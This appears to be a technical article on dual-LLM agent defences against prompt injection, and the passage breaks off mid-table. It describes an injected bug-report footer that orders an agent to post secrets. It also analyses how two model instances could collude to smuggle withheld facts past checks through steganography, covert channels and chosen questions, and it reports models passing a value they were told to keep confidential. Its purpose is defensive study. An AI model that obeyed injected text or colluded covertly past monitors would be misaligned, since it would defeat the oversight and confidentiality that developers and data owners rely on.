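# Collusion between privileged and quarantined model instances in dual-LLM agents

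## How a dual-LLM agent separates planning from reading

A dual-LLM agent is a program in which two instances of a large language model (LLM) share one job. Each instance is a separate run with its own input, and both may use the same model. The privileged instance takes the user's request, plans the work and calls tools, which are functions that act on the outside world, for example by sending an email or changing a calendar. The quarantined instance reads whatever the agent fetches and has no tools. Ordinary software called the controller runs both instances and decides what passes between them.

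The programmer Simon Willison proposed this arrangement in April 2023 to stop hostile text from steering an agent. The barrier between the two instances could also keep knowledge from the instance that holds the tools. That use raises a different concern, collusion, in which the two instances might jointly pass along information that the design should withhold. How serious this concern is depends first on what crosses the barrier, which varies considerably between designs.

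### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is possible because an LLM takes in its instructions and its material as one run of text. It may therefore obey a sentence inside an email or a web page as if the user had given the order, as Dongol explains in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026). Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on a public code repository. An attacker files a normal-looking report whose footer, disguised as a system message, tells the agent to open a file of secrets and post the contents as a reply. Developers can train a model to ignore such footers or run a detector over incoming text. Both help against known attacks, but neither guarantees protection. Dongol points to work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences.

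The alternative is to build the system so that a fooled model can do little harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) states the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

### Willison's design

Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) assumes that the quarantined instance may go rogue at any moment, so its unfiltered output must never reach the privileged instance. The controller stores that output under a name, such as `$VAR2`, and gives the privileged instance only the name. The privileged instance can pass this opaque variable to a tool but cannot read its contents.

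Willison's example is a user who asks for a summary of the latest email.

| Step | What the controller does | What the privileged instance sees | What the quarantined instance sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passes on the user's request | The request | Nothing |
| 2 | Fetches the email, as the privileged instance has asked, and stores it as `$VAR1` | The name `$VAR1` | Nothing |
| 3 | Takes the privileged instance's order "Summarize this: `$VAR1`", swaps the name for the email's text and starts the quarantined instance | Only the order it wrote | The order and the whole email |
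| 4 | Stores the summary as `$VAR2` and reports completion | The name `$VAR2` | The summary it has just written |
| 5 | Takes a line of text containing `$VAR2` from the privileged instance, fills in the summary and shows it to the user | Only the line it wrote | Nothing more |

Suppose the email contains an order to delete the user's mailbox. The quarantined instance may well try to obey, but it has no tool for deleting anything, and the privileged instance never reads the order. The attacker can still spoil the answer, which is the only thing an injection can do in Dongol's formal model of the dual-LLM pattern.

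A corrupted answer can still do harm because a human reads it. Willison worried that a summary could lead the user to copy private data onto a hostile website. He also called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and its protection fails if a single mistake in the controller lets untrusted text reach the privileged instance.

### Opaque variables only

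An agent whose planner sees nothing but names can still do a fair amount. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, drew the boundary with a definition. A task is data-independent if one sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the fetched data turn out to be, with variable names standing in for the data themselves. Write S(d) for the set of tool-call sequences that solve the task when the data are d. The task is data-independent when these sets have at least one member in common:

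$$\bigcap_{d \in D} S(d) \neq \varnothing$$

Sending the three latest emails to a colleague as a chat message meets the condition, because the agent fetches the emails and then sends them, passing them by name. Sending a summary of them also meets it, provided a quarantined instance writes the summary. A request to check those emails for a meeting invitation and create a calendar event if there is one does not meet it, because the right next step depends on what the emails contain, and the planner has no way to find that out.

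Data-dependent tasks are more common in some lines of work than in others. Costa and colleagues sorted the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that sets agents 97 user tasks in four simulated environments. Data-dependent tasks made up 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues give the example of an agent that fixes bugs. A planner that may not read the bug report has to guess what is wrong in a repository of perhaps thousands of files.

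One workaround is to keep the variables opaque and move the decision into the controller. According to Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), the privileged instance in CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, writes a complete plan before the agent observes anything, and an interpreter then carries it out. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby (2026) classes CaMeL as a refinement of the dual-LLM pattern that adds code generation and information-flow control, which labels data by origin and keeps them out of sensitive tool calls.

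Such a plan can contain branches, so the interpreter can act on a yes-or-no answer that the planner never sees, but the planner has to include every branch in advance. Foerster and colleagues tried this approach on agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a cookie banner or an unexpected login page can appear at any step. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the frontier models they were built on. Branching doesn't help when the untrusted data specify what to do, as with a request to carry out today's items on a to-do list.

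### Typed answers

Willison's original design allowed an exception for a quarantined instance that only sorts text into fixed categories, because the controller can verify that the output is exactly one of those categories before passing it on. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) generalized this in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. Their quarantined instance may return whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the developer has vetted, while free text stays in opaque variables. The security argument is that a typed answer has no room for an instruction. They also cap the length of any list of values, because a long enough list might decode into something else. They don't restrict what the privileged instance may pass to the quarantined one, since the quarantined instance cannot choose actions.

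They built three agents this way and compared each with an undefended twin:

- A shopping agent has the quarantined instance turn every product review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The planner works from the median scores. It bought the right product in 22.4% of cases, against 21.8% without the defence.
- A calendar agent receives the other party's proposed times as choices from a fixed set of slots, with the description of the meeting in an opaque variable. It succeeded in 91% of email threads, against 90%.
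- A bug-fixing agent receives a bug category, file numbers, line ranges and a few similar fields in place of the report. It fixed 45.0% of bugs, against 68.3%.

Injections succeeded against the undefended agents in 31.7%, 63.0% and 98.9% of attempts respectively, and never against the defended ones. The design of the defended agents nearly guarantees those zeros, so their task success rates are more informative. The restriction does not measurably reduce task success when a few numbers capture what the planner needs, but the agent loses about a third of its successes when the wording of the report matters. An attacker can also still lie within the permitted form, for instance by writing a review that earns a misleading score, and Jacob and colleagues say their method does not prevent this.

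### Labels, and the FIDES planner

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, bases its use of typed answers on two labels attached to each piece of data. The integrity label records whether the data come from a trusted source, where integrity means that untrusted data do not influence trusted decisions. The confidentiality label lists the permitted readers, where confidentiality means that protected data do not reach unauthorized people.

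When the agent combines data, the result carries the restrictions of every source. Suppose it writes a note using an outside email that Alice and Bob may read and a company file that Bob and Carol may read. The note is untrusted because the email is, and only Bob may read the note because only he may read both sources. A policy can then bar the agent from making a payment based on the note or sending the note to Carol.

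The planner checks these labels whenever a tool returns a result. If the result has a stricter label than the material the privileged instance has already read, FIDES stores it in a variable. Otherwise, the privileged instance sees it directly. The privileged instance can ask a quarantined instance a question about a variable and require the answer in a fixed format, which is enforced by constrained decoding, a method that blocks any output that would break the format. The privileged instance can then read the answer with a tool called `inspect`, but everything it does afterwards carries the answer's label. FIDES ranks its data types by how much information they can hold, so a policy can allow a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email to influence an action but not allow free text from the same email to do so.

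This lets the planner handle the meeting request that the opaque-variable planner could not. The planner requests a one-word answer on whether the emails contain an invitation, and reads it. If the answer is yes, the planner has a quarantined instance extract the date and participants into a new variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

The published tests of FIDES provide limited evidence about typed answers. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their AgentDojo runs because most of the tasks did not need it. In those runs, 152 injections succeeded against an agent with no defence and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, since the planner could still open an untrusted variable and continue. With the checks on, none succeeded, so keeping untrusted data in variables accounted for most of the drop and the checks before each tool call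 stopped the rest. The three agents of Jacob and colleagues provide better evidence about typed answers.

### Free-text summaries

Designing a good set of typed answers takes work, and Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to choose the fields for their bug-fixing agent. A looser design avoids this work by letting the privileged instance read prose. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, includes a dual-LLM defence of this kind. A quarantined instance summarises every tool result, and the privileged instance reads the summary instead of the original. Under a standing prompt, the quarantined instance must report facts briefly, describe any embedded instruction without repeating it, and copy word for word only such things as filenames and numbers. In the experiments, the same model filled both roles.

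A planner that reads summaries can handle the meeting request, the bug report and any other task whose essentials fit in a summary. It does worse when exact text matters. On a coding test in which several agents fixed different issues in one repository, the defence lowered the share of issues solved by 9.2 percentage points (95% interval 4.5 to 14.0) with no attack under way. None of the other three defences in the comparison detectably lowered that share.

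The ORBIT version also loses the guarantee that was the point of the original design. Willison warned that an instance that has read a hostile prompt may reproduce it in its output, perhaps in altered form, so he wanted none of that output to reach the privileged instance. The ORBIT version instead relies on asking the quarantined instance to leave instructions out, even though the attacker's text is addressed to that same instance. The quarantined instance may nearly always comply, but the reported experiments cannot establish how often, because they covered harmful requests from users, compromised agents and collusion among agents, but not prompt injection.

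### The design in use

Microsoft announced FIDES on 20 May 2026 as part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, so developers no longer have to build this design from research papers. Microsoft still marks the feature as experimental. By default, FIDES replaces every untrusted tool result with a variable reference and has a quarantined model read the result. That model has no tools and gives a single reply to each query. Microsoft's sample code uses a small model, GPT-4o mini, for this role. Developers label their own data sources, and FIDES treats any tool they forget to label as trusted and public.

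By default, the software hides data from the privileged instance if they are untrusted, whether or not they are confidential. The privileged instance can therefore read a trusted but private file, and the software intervenes only when that instance tries to post something to a public channel. Costa and colleagues ran their tests in much the same way. Their FIDES rule, as written, would put confidential data behind a variable as well as untrusted data, but in the evaluation they created variables only for integrity and relied on checks on outgoing calls to protect confidentiality. The mechanism for keeping a secret from the privileged instance therefore already exists, but their results do not show whether it would work.

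## What the design assumes, and the argument that the instances could collude

Willison designed the barrier in a dual-LLM agent to contain one bad instance. He expects the quarantined instance, which has no tools, to go rogue, so the agent can tolerate it lying, obeying an attacker or writing nonsense. The design requires much more of the privileged instance, which has tools. It must serve the user, take each answer from the quarantined instance at face value and look for nothing in it beyond what it asked for. The design therefore assumes that only the quarantined instance ever misbehaves, and that the privileged instance never helps it. This assumption excludes cases where the two instances cooperate.

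### Where the threat models place the adversary

A threat model states what an adversary can do and what the designer assumes. The threat models for dual-LLM agents place the adversary outside the agent.

| Work | What the adversary controls | What the designer trusts | The harm in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison | Emails, web pages and other outside text, and through them whatever the quarantined instance writes | The user, the controller and the privileged instance | Harmful tool calls, and private data leaving the user's accounts |
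| Costa and colleagues | Data that tools fetch from untrusted sources | The models, their standing prompts, the tool descriptions and the user's messages | Harmful tool calls, and confidential data reaching people who may not read them |
| Jacob and colleagues | Reviews, emails and bug reports from third parties | The user's request and the developer's list of answer types | An agent that abandons its task for the attacker's |
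| Dongol | The untrusted content, and the quarantined instance's answer to every query | The plan, the monitor that approves tool calls, and trusted inputs | An outsider learning user data that the plan alone would not have disclosed |

Dongol makes the most pessimistic assumption about the quarantined instance. He lets the attacker choose the rule it uses to answer queries, and that rule can use anything in the query, including secrets. But he also assumes that a trusted planner fixes the plan before any untrusted text arrives, and he counts a leak only when an outsider can see a difference in the agent's outgoing calls. A secret that reached the planner and went no further would not count. He excludes multi-agent systems and side channels.

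FIDES comes closer with its confidentiality labels, but these list only people as permitted readers. No label stops the model itself from reading a file, and the planner may open any variable with `inspect`. FIDES hides data in variables mainly to avoid tighter limits on the planner's later tool calls. A developer who wanted to keep the data from the planner would have to remove `inspect` or restrict it to typed answers.

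Jacob and colleagues place no limit on what the planner may pass to the reader. This is sound against an outside attacker, but if information must be kept from the planner itself, the planner can use that freedom to choose its own questions and tell the reader what information to return. A FIDES planner also supplies the output format with each query, so it would decide how much information each answer can hold.

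None of this is a mistake in those papers, because they set out to stop prompt injection, and the planner is not working with an outsider who plants an instruction in an email.

### Withholding knowledge from the planner

A developer might want to keep a fact from the planner because the fact belongs to someone else. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents coordinating a military evacuation. One holds classified intelligence about enemy positions, and the other plans the routes but is not cleared to receive it. Sharing the intelligence would help both agents bring people home safely, but it could expose the source.

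A developer might also want to limit the planner's capabilities. Many harmful plans need more than one kind of knowledge, such as technical skill and an understanding of the people and institutions that could get in the way. A planner confined to one domain could be useful there and still lack the knowledge to cause trouble elsewhere. This use departs further from Willison's because the developer no longer assumes that the planner will behave well.

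A barrier also cannot withhold what a model learned in training. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) distinguishes a model's local knowledge, which is in its input, from its global knowledge, which is in its trained parameters. A controller governs only the input. An LLM trained on a large body of text has already learned how companies work in general, so a developer can withhold only facts that training did not supply, such as private, recent or very specific ones.

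For example, a laboratory might use an agent to order materials. Its supplier file contains quotations, product data and years of correspondence. The correspondence contains scattered details about who owns which firm, who fills whose orders and who approves a sale. The laboratory wants a planner that can compare offers and place orders but cannot work around the suppliers' own arrangements, so the planner must not learn these details. The quarantined instance reads the whole file and returns a price, a delivery date and a suitability grade from 0 to 10 for each supplier and material, similar to the grades in Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent. The grade should not depend on who owns the supplier.

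The laboratory should delete the sensitive details if it can, which would remove the problem. But someone has to find them in years of letters, and if a model does that, the laboratory has to trust that model instead. In other cases, deleting the sensitive material would spoil the answer because the answer depends on it.

The adversary in this example is a quarantined instance trying to pass information on. It already has the protected file, sees the query and writes every answer, and it may be a copy of the model that will read those answers. An attacker who writes a hostile email, by contrast, has to guess what the agent is doing and get past a model that may ignore the email. The protected file doesn't need to contain any hostile text. It belongs to the laboratory, so an integrity check would rate it as trusted and give no reason to hide it from the planner.

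### Why a rule that protects integrity can fail for confidentiality

In Costa and colleagues' formal model, integrity and confidentiality mirror each other. Combining two sources narrows the list of people allowed to read the result and widens the list of people who could have written it. This symmetry does not show that a barrier that works in one direction will work in the other.

Typed answers restrict commands more than they restrict facts. A command needs free text, which a whole number can't hold, but an answer can convey a fact whenever it would have been different had the fact been different.

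In the bug-fixing agent of Jacob and colleagues, for example, no attacker can give the agent an order through file and line numbers, but the planner can still learn from them where the fault probably lies. The agent is meant to pass on what the bug report reveals. If the location of the fault were secret, passing on the same numbers would be a complete breach.

The two goals also require different limits on how much information can pass. Costa and colleagues accept yes-or-no answers from untrusted sources because a single bit is unlikely to amount to an injection. For confidentiality, one bit can be the entire secret, such as whether two suppliers have the same owner. Costa and colleagues add that small answers are less useful for smuggling data out. That is true when the secret is a long document and the agent gets a single answer, but much less true when the secret is short or the agent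 asks hundreds of questions.

Confidentiality is also harder to check. The controller can confirm that a grade is a whole number between 0 and 10, which rules out an injected instruction. To confirm that the grade leaks nothing, the controller would have to know why the reader chose 7 when 8 was just as defensible, and it can't determine that from the number.

### What counts as collusion

Motwani and colleagues define collusion as coordination between agents that departs from the rules the system's designer intended. In secret collusion, the agents coordinate through messages that look innocent. In a dual-LLM agent designed to keep certain facts with the reader, collusion means that the two instances work together to pass those facts on.

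The information part of this definition can be made precise. Let $s$ be the withheld fact, $x$ everything that properly bears on the query, and $a$ the answer. An honest reader's answer depends on $x$ alone. The answer gives something away beyond that if, for two possible values of the fact,

$$P(a \mid x, s) \neq P(a \mid x, s').$$

Holding $x$ fixed matters because honest answers can also reveal information. Firms with the same owner may quote similar prices, so a planner could infer something about ownership from prices that the reader copied correctly. The inequality isolates the additional dependence, such as a grade that changes with ownership when the offers are otherwise identical.

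An inequality of this kind shows a leak, but one careless instance can cause a leak on its own. The word "jointly" adds two conditions. The planner has to treat the answer as evidence about the withheld fact, and the reader's pattern has to exist, or persist, because it conveys that fact. Neither condition requires intent to deceive. Motwani and colleagues stress that collusion can result from optimising a badly specified objective, with no assumption about what the agents intend.

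Several other things can go wrong in the ordering agent and look similar from outside.

| Case | What happens in the ordering agent | Why it is not collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A supplier's brochure contains an instruction to grade its products 10, and the reader obeys | An outside author steers the reader and misleads the planner |
| Honest over-sharing | The reader has room for a comment and mentions a supplier's parent company because it seems helpful | The reader discloses the fact openly, whether or not the planner has any use for it |
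| Error | The reader confuses two suppliers and returns the wrong price | The mistake does not track the withheld fact |
| A shared habit | Both instances run the same model, which tends to think poorly of subsidiaries, so the reader grades them lower and the planner can guess why | The reader would grade them lower for any planner |

Over-sharing is common. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for privacy in multi-agent systems, covers 4,979 runs with five production models in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Its violation rate was 68.8% for messages between agents and 27.2% for final outputs. A developer who finds a protected fact in the traffic between two instances should therefore suspect carelessness before collusion. Typed answers help prevent careless leaks because an answer restricted to a grade can't include a stray remark about a parent company.

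A shared habit is harder to tell from collusion, because the planner may learn exactly as much from either. A developer can test for the difference by replacing the planner with one that ignores the reader's grades, or by stopping the reader from finding out what the planner did. A habit will stay as it was, whereas a pattern that arose because it worked should fade, or at least stop improving. A developer who measures a habit can correct for it once, but two instances that gain from passing the fact may find another way to do so after each correction.

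### Two hard cases

Dineen and colleagues tested whether models need an agreement to collude. In the basic version, one model saw a confidential value and was told to keep it confidential, while a second model had to guess the value from the first one's choice among ordinary sentences. The two had no code or shared history, and after each round they learned only whether the guess was right. Pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the study, still eventually passed the value reliably.

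The models colluded, even though nobody proposed it and the sender had been instructed to keep the value confidential. The sender's choices came to depend on the secret, the receiver learned to read them, and the pattern grew because it succeeded. A definition of collusion that required an agreement would exclude this case, which is the one a developer is least likely to notice. One could object that the models did what the experimenters rewarded. The team scored only when the receiver found the value, so the score rewarded what the instruction prohibited, and it is fair to ask which of them the designer intended. But the definition depends on what the design should withhold, and the instruction specifies that.

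The opposite problem is that one party can extract a secret from another that is only doing its job. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes an attack in which a website offers an agent several different resources and infers the user's private circumstances from the ones it opens. The paper calls this a behavioural covert channel. A covert channel is any route that carries information although nobody meant it to. The agent is not cooperating with the website, since it would have made the same choices if nobody were watching.

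A planner could do the same to an honest reader. Suppose it requests a grade for supplier B's suitability for an order that must not go to the owner of supplier A. A truthful grade of 0 reveals that the two suppliers share an owner. The reader has followed its instructions, so this is one-sided inference and not collusion. It requires no hidden code, but it still exposes the laboratory's secret.

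Dongol compares the agent with an honest version of itself to separate leaks from disclosure by design, but that comparison will not always catch this. In one of his examples, an agent reads a guess at a secret and replies only whether the guess is right, so each run reveals one bit. But for any two possible secrets, some guess would get different replies, so his criterion would also accept an injection that sends the whole secret. Likewise, if a planner may ask anything, an honest reader can disclose almost everything, and the comparison rules out very little. A developer therefore needs a list of facts to withhold, and preferably fixed questions as well. Jacob and colleagues used fixed questions in their shopping agent, which asks for the same two grades for every review.

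### The argument in six premises

With inference set aside, the argument that the two instances could collude in secret needs six premises.

1. The quarantined instance's answers reach the planner. They do in the ordering agent, and they do wherever a planner reads typed answers or summaries. A planner that handles only opaque variables does not read them, though it may still learn something from an implicit flow, meaning information revealed by which step a program takes.
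2. The answers leave room for choice. The price leaves almost none, because the controller can compare it with the quotation. An estimated delivery date leaves some, and the suitability grade leaves the most. The amount that fits into such choices is the answer's hidden capacity: the number of bits that an instance can convey by choosing among answers a checker would accept.
3. Language models can hide a message in an ordinary-looking answer and recover it at the other end. Hiding a message this way is called steganography.
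4. The two instances share a code. According to Motwani and colleagues, both sides have to settle on the possible messages, on a way of encoding them and on a way of decoding them, without discussing any of it openly. They may manage this by converging on whatever choice stands out to both, and an approximate match may be enough. Shared expectations, the associations that two instances have in common before they exchange anything, could supply one.
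5. Both instances are disposed to use the code. The reader has to send, and the planner has to look. Motwani and colleagues argue that an incentive exists whenever collusion helps the agents' main goal and only detected collusion costs them anything.
6. The checks between the instances do not remove the message. The controller might reject odd answers, round the grades, or have another model inspect or rewrite what passes through.

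If all six premises hold, the planner learns something the developer meant to keep from it. Whether this causes harm depends on what the planner can do with the information. The argument needs all six premises, so a developer can prevent this kind of collusion by reliably making any one of them false.

The first two premises are the easiest to settle, because a developer can read the answer format and count the possible answers before running any model. The third, fourth and sixth require experiments, whose results may change with each new model. Disposition is the hardest to measure, because an instance that never passed a secret in testing may have lacked the ability or the opportunity.

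The third and fourth premises matter only if somebody checks the messages between the instances. In an agent that passes free-text summaries without inspecting them, the reader can state plainly who owns the supplier, and the planner needs no special skill to understand it. Stricter formats and better monitoring force two cooperating instances to rely on steganography.

Multiplying the premises' probabilities as if they were independent would also be wrong. Running one model in both roles may make the instances both better able to form a code and more disposed to collude. In Dineen and colleagues' experiments, a shared reward gave the models a reason to pass the secret, and the accompanying feedback helped them build the code.

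## How much information the quarantined instance's answers can carry

In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from passing on the confidential data it needs to do its job. Blocking files and messages is not enough, because a program can also signal through things not meant for communication, such as how long it takes to run. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, applies the problem to LLM agents and concedes that a defender cannot stop the leak entirely, since an agent that can either send a message or stay silent already conveys one bit. The realistic aim is to keep the number of bits small and measure what remains.

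The laboratory's ordering agent raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Its quarantined instance has to use the whole supplier file but pass on only prices, delivery dates and grades. The collusion argument depends partly on the premises that these answers reach the planner and that they leave room for choice, and a developer can test both largely by counting.

### Counting the possible answers

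Suppose the controller passes $n$ answers to the planner and each answer is one of $K$ options. The answers can then form $K^n$ different sequences. The planner sees one of them, so the most it can learn is

$$\log_2 K^n = n \log_2 K \text{ bits.}$$

Answers totalling $k$ bits can distinguish at most $2^k$ possibilities. This bound holds for any reader, any file and any code the two instances might share. *L3M* (2026), which describes a runtime that meters what agents pass on, relies on the same reasoning. A message cannot convey more information about a secret than the message's own entropy, and a choice among $N$ options has at most $\log_2 N$ bits of entropy, whatever the sender read before choosing.

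| Answer type | Options | Bits per answer | Bits over 100 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| One item from a list of three | 3 | 1.58 | 158 |
| Grade from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.46 | 346 |
| Two such grades, as for each review in the shopping agent of Jacob and colleagues | 121 | 6.92 | 692 |
| Double-precision floating-point number | up to $2^{64}$ | up to 64 | up to 6,400 |

Jacob and colleagues allow the quarantined instance to return a floating-point number because it cannot hold an instruction, but it has room for eight characters of plain text, or eighteen grades. Their integer type has no upper limit. The shopping agent's scores carry little information only because the developers restricted them to the range from 0 to 10.

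Failures can make the real count larger than the table suggests. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that stay in use across many requests, tells its quarantined instance to return an explicit failure value when it cannot complete a query and the format provides one. A yes-or-no answer then has three outcomes and carries 1.58 bits. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) makes the same adjustment for refusals, so a gate that admits $D$ kinds of request and refuses everything else has $D+1$ outcomes.

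A choice among three items carries 1.58 bits only if the planner already knows the items. If the quarantined instance writes the items after reading the file, their wording also carries information, which *L3M* counts as it would ordinary text. A developer should therefore fix the list of items in advance, as Jacob and colleagues do.

How much 346 bits can reveal depends on the secret. Suppose the laboratory deals with twenty suppliers and wants to hide which of them share an owner. There are about 52 trillion ways to group twenty suppliers by owner, so 46 bits are enough to identify the correct grouping. Fourteen of the hundred grades the agent returns could therefore carry the complete ownership picture. In practice the secret takes even fewer bits, because most suppliers are independent and the planner can guess that.

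### One bit of influence in FIDES

Costa and colleagues built a version of this count into FIDES. They order data types by how much information each can hold:

$$\text{bool} \sqsubseteq \text{enum}[a, b, c] \sqsubseteq \text{string}$$

The symbol $\sqsubseteq$ means "holds no more than". In this ordering, a yes-or-no value is lowest, a choice from a fixed list is above it, and free text, which has no limit, is at the top. FIDES attaches each value's type to its security label. If the planner extracts a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email, the result has the label "untrusted, yes or no". A policy can accept that label for an important action because the untrusted data can then influence the action through only one bit.

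This is a reasonable tradeoff for integrity. An attacker who controls the answer to "is there a meeting request?" can cause an unwanted calendar entry, but cannot make the agent do anything outside the planner's plan. Controlling twenty such answers gives the attacker more branches to choose from, but only branches already in that plan.

Confidentiality differs because the bits accumulate. When FIDES combines two pieces of data, it gives the result the lowest label that covers both. Combining two yes-or-no answers therefore gives

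$$\text{bool} \sqcup \text{bool} = \text{bool},$$

where $\sqcup$ stands for the combination. The same holds for twenty answers. The planner's context still has the label "yes or no" although the answers in it can now separate $2^{20}$ possibilities, which is slightly more than a million. The type in the label records the largest kind of answer that the planner has read and does not count how many it has read.

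The published policies check only the latest action, so they don't count the quarantined instance's answers. Costa and colleagues note that the software could easily keep the whole labelled history and check a rule over it. A developer could then add a limit such as "no more than ten answers from the supplier file".

### What a checker would accept

The bound of $n \log_2 K$ covers everything an answer can convey, including what the laboratory wants the planner to know. A grade of 9 where the planner expected a 2 is useful information. Hidden capacity leaves that part out and counts only the choices that remain after a checker has ruled out wrong answers. If a checker who can read the file would accept $A_i$ different answers to question $i$, the hidden capacity of $n$ answers is

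$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 A_i.$$

The three fields of the ordering agent come out quite differently:

- The price has one correct value, which stands in the quotation. Since $\log_2 1 = 0$, the field has no hidden capacity.
- An estimated delivery date for which the checker would accept either of two days leaves one bit.
- A grade for which the checker would accept 6, 7 or 8 leaves $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. Over 100 pages that comes to about 158 bits.

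So less than half of the grades' total capacity is available for hidden use, but that is still more than three times the 46 bits in the ownership example. The figure of three acceptable grades is an assumption. A laboratory could replace it by having several people grade the same pages independently and measuring how much their grades differ.

The price field can carry hidden information unless somebody compares it with the quotation. A price below 1,000 euros, given to the cent, has 100,000 possible values, so it can carry up to 16.6 bits. A quarantined reader that is willing to lie can use all 16.6 bits, but it would have to return false prices, which the supplier's invoice would expose even if the controller never checked.

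The same holds for grades outside the accepted range. If the laboratory checks one page in ten at random, a reader that returns an indefensible grade on twenty pages would escape detection only about 12% of the time. A reader that keeps to defensible grades would not be caught even if the laboratory checked every page. Hidden capacity is therefore the relevant figure when someone checks the agent's answers, and total capacity when no one does.

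Both figures are upper limits. To reach 158 bits, the two instances would need a code that uses every free choice, and the planner would have to decode it without seeing the pages. Experiments would have to show whether language models can do this. No experiment is needed when the limit is low enough, because a format that holds ten bits cannot carry 46, however skilled the models are.

### Questions the planner chooses

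A planner that writes its own questions can learn a specific fact from truthful yes-or-no answers, without any hidden capacity. Suppose it wants to know who owns supplier B, and a company register lists about a million firms. It can ask whether the owner is in the first half of the register, then ask about half of the remaining firms, and so on. Twenty answers are enough to identify the owner, because they can distinguish $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, firms. This is again one-sided inference, which requires neither a dishonest reader nor a shared code.

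Existing designs leave this route open. A FIDES planner writes its own queries. In *SPA*, the planner writes the objective and selects the inputs for every quarantined step, while the reader's standing instructions never change. Those instructions tell the reader to complete the objective and to resolve relationships and implicit connections that the inputs reasonably support. This suits most work, but in the ordering agent it would have the reader piece together who owns which firm from scattered letters whenever a planner's objective required it. The reader also has no memory of the plan, so it could not detect that twenty harmless-looking questions were narrowing down one fact.

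Some designs, such as CaMeL, fix the plan before the agent reads any data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with FIDES, whose planner can read a variable's contents partway through and change the plan.

A fixed plan does not by itself reduce the number of bits the answers can carry. Twenty questions written in advance can separate a million possibilities as well as questions chosen one at a time, provided each asks about a different property. But the planner can no longer follow up on a surprising answer with a new question. A developer can also read the complete list of questions before anyone opens the file, and remove some. In a system like CaMeL, the answers go to the interpreter instead of the planner during that run. They still reach the planner if it sees the results before it writes its next plan, which is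 one reason to clear its history between requests.

Dongol's uniform relative security can express what a fixed list of questions may reveal. It compares the agent with an honest version whose inputs are fixed before the secrets are known. His basic criterion also compares the agent with an honest version, but it is too lenient for this purpose because the honest version may use a different input for each pair of secrets. Under the stricter criterion, the honest agent in his guessing example answers one particular guess, and an agent that sends the whole secret fails.

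Dongol also defines a disclosure bound. Let $\delta$ be a function that returns the part of the secrets the plan may reveal. An agent discloses at most $\delta$ if any two runs with the same inputs and the same value of $\delta$ look identical to the observer. For the ordering agent, $\delta$ would return the prices, delivery dates and grades that a correct reading of the offers supports. Dongol proves that if the honest agent keeps to such a bound and the real agent passes his criterion, the real agent keeps to it too. The proof assumes a trusted planner, so it does not extend to a planner that picks its questions to find something out.

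In the safest version, the developer writes the questions, as Jacob and colleagues did for their shopping agent. The agent then cannot handle a request that nobody foresaw. If the laboratory needs to know whether a supplier ships on dry ice and no question covers it, the planner has to proceed without the answer or wait for the developer to add a question.

### Information in the steps an agent takes

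Going back to opaque variables would stop the planner from reading answers, but the planner could still learn from which steps the agent takes (implicit flows).

FIDES leaves implicit flows out deliberately. Costa and colleagues prove that it can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take two versions of the data, $d_1$ and $d_2$, that differ only in their confidential part, and let $g$ be the effect of one particular sequence of steps. Explicit secrecy requires that

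$$g(d_1) =_L g(d_2),$$

where $=_L$ means that the public parts are equal. In other words, the same steps must leave the same public traces whatever the secret is. The definition does not ask whether a different secret would have led to different steps. An observer who sees the order of the tool calls can therefore still infer something, and timing and the length of network packets fall outside the model altogether.

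Costa and colleagues made this choice because few agents would be of much use under the stronger property, noninterference, which requires that nothing public depend on the secret in any way. Once an agent had used a tool that may read confidential data, it could no longer use any tool that may write something public. TaintDroid, which tracks private data inside Android phones, makes the same compromise, as do web browsers.

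The amount of information depends on how many different runs the observer can tell apart. Metere counts runs the same way as answers. An agent with ten permitted kinds of call, plus refusal, has eleven outcomes at each step. Over eight steps that gives $11^8$, or about 214 million, possible runs, which is 27.7 bits. The computer-use plans that Foerster and colleagues tested had about 40 branches each. A planner that later learned which way each two-way branch went could gain at most about 40 bits.

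#### Dongol's verdicts on dual-LLM agents

Dongol tested three small dual-LLM agents for such leaks, using proofs checked by the Isabelle/HOL proof assistant. In each agent, the plan reads the user's private notes and an attacker's email, queries the quarantined instance about both, and uses the answer in a message to the attacker. The attacker chooses how the quarantined instance answers.

| Agent | What happens to the answer | Verdict |
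|---|---|---|
| Untagged | The plan sends it to the attacker | Leaks, because the quarantined instance can quote the notes |
| Tagged | The interpreter marks it private, since it draws on the notes, and the monitor refuses to send it | Secure however the quarantined instance behaves, but leaks if the attacker can see the contents of refused requests |
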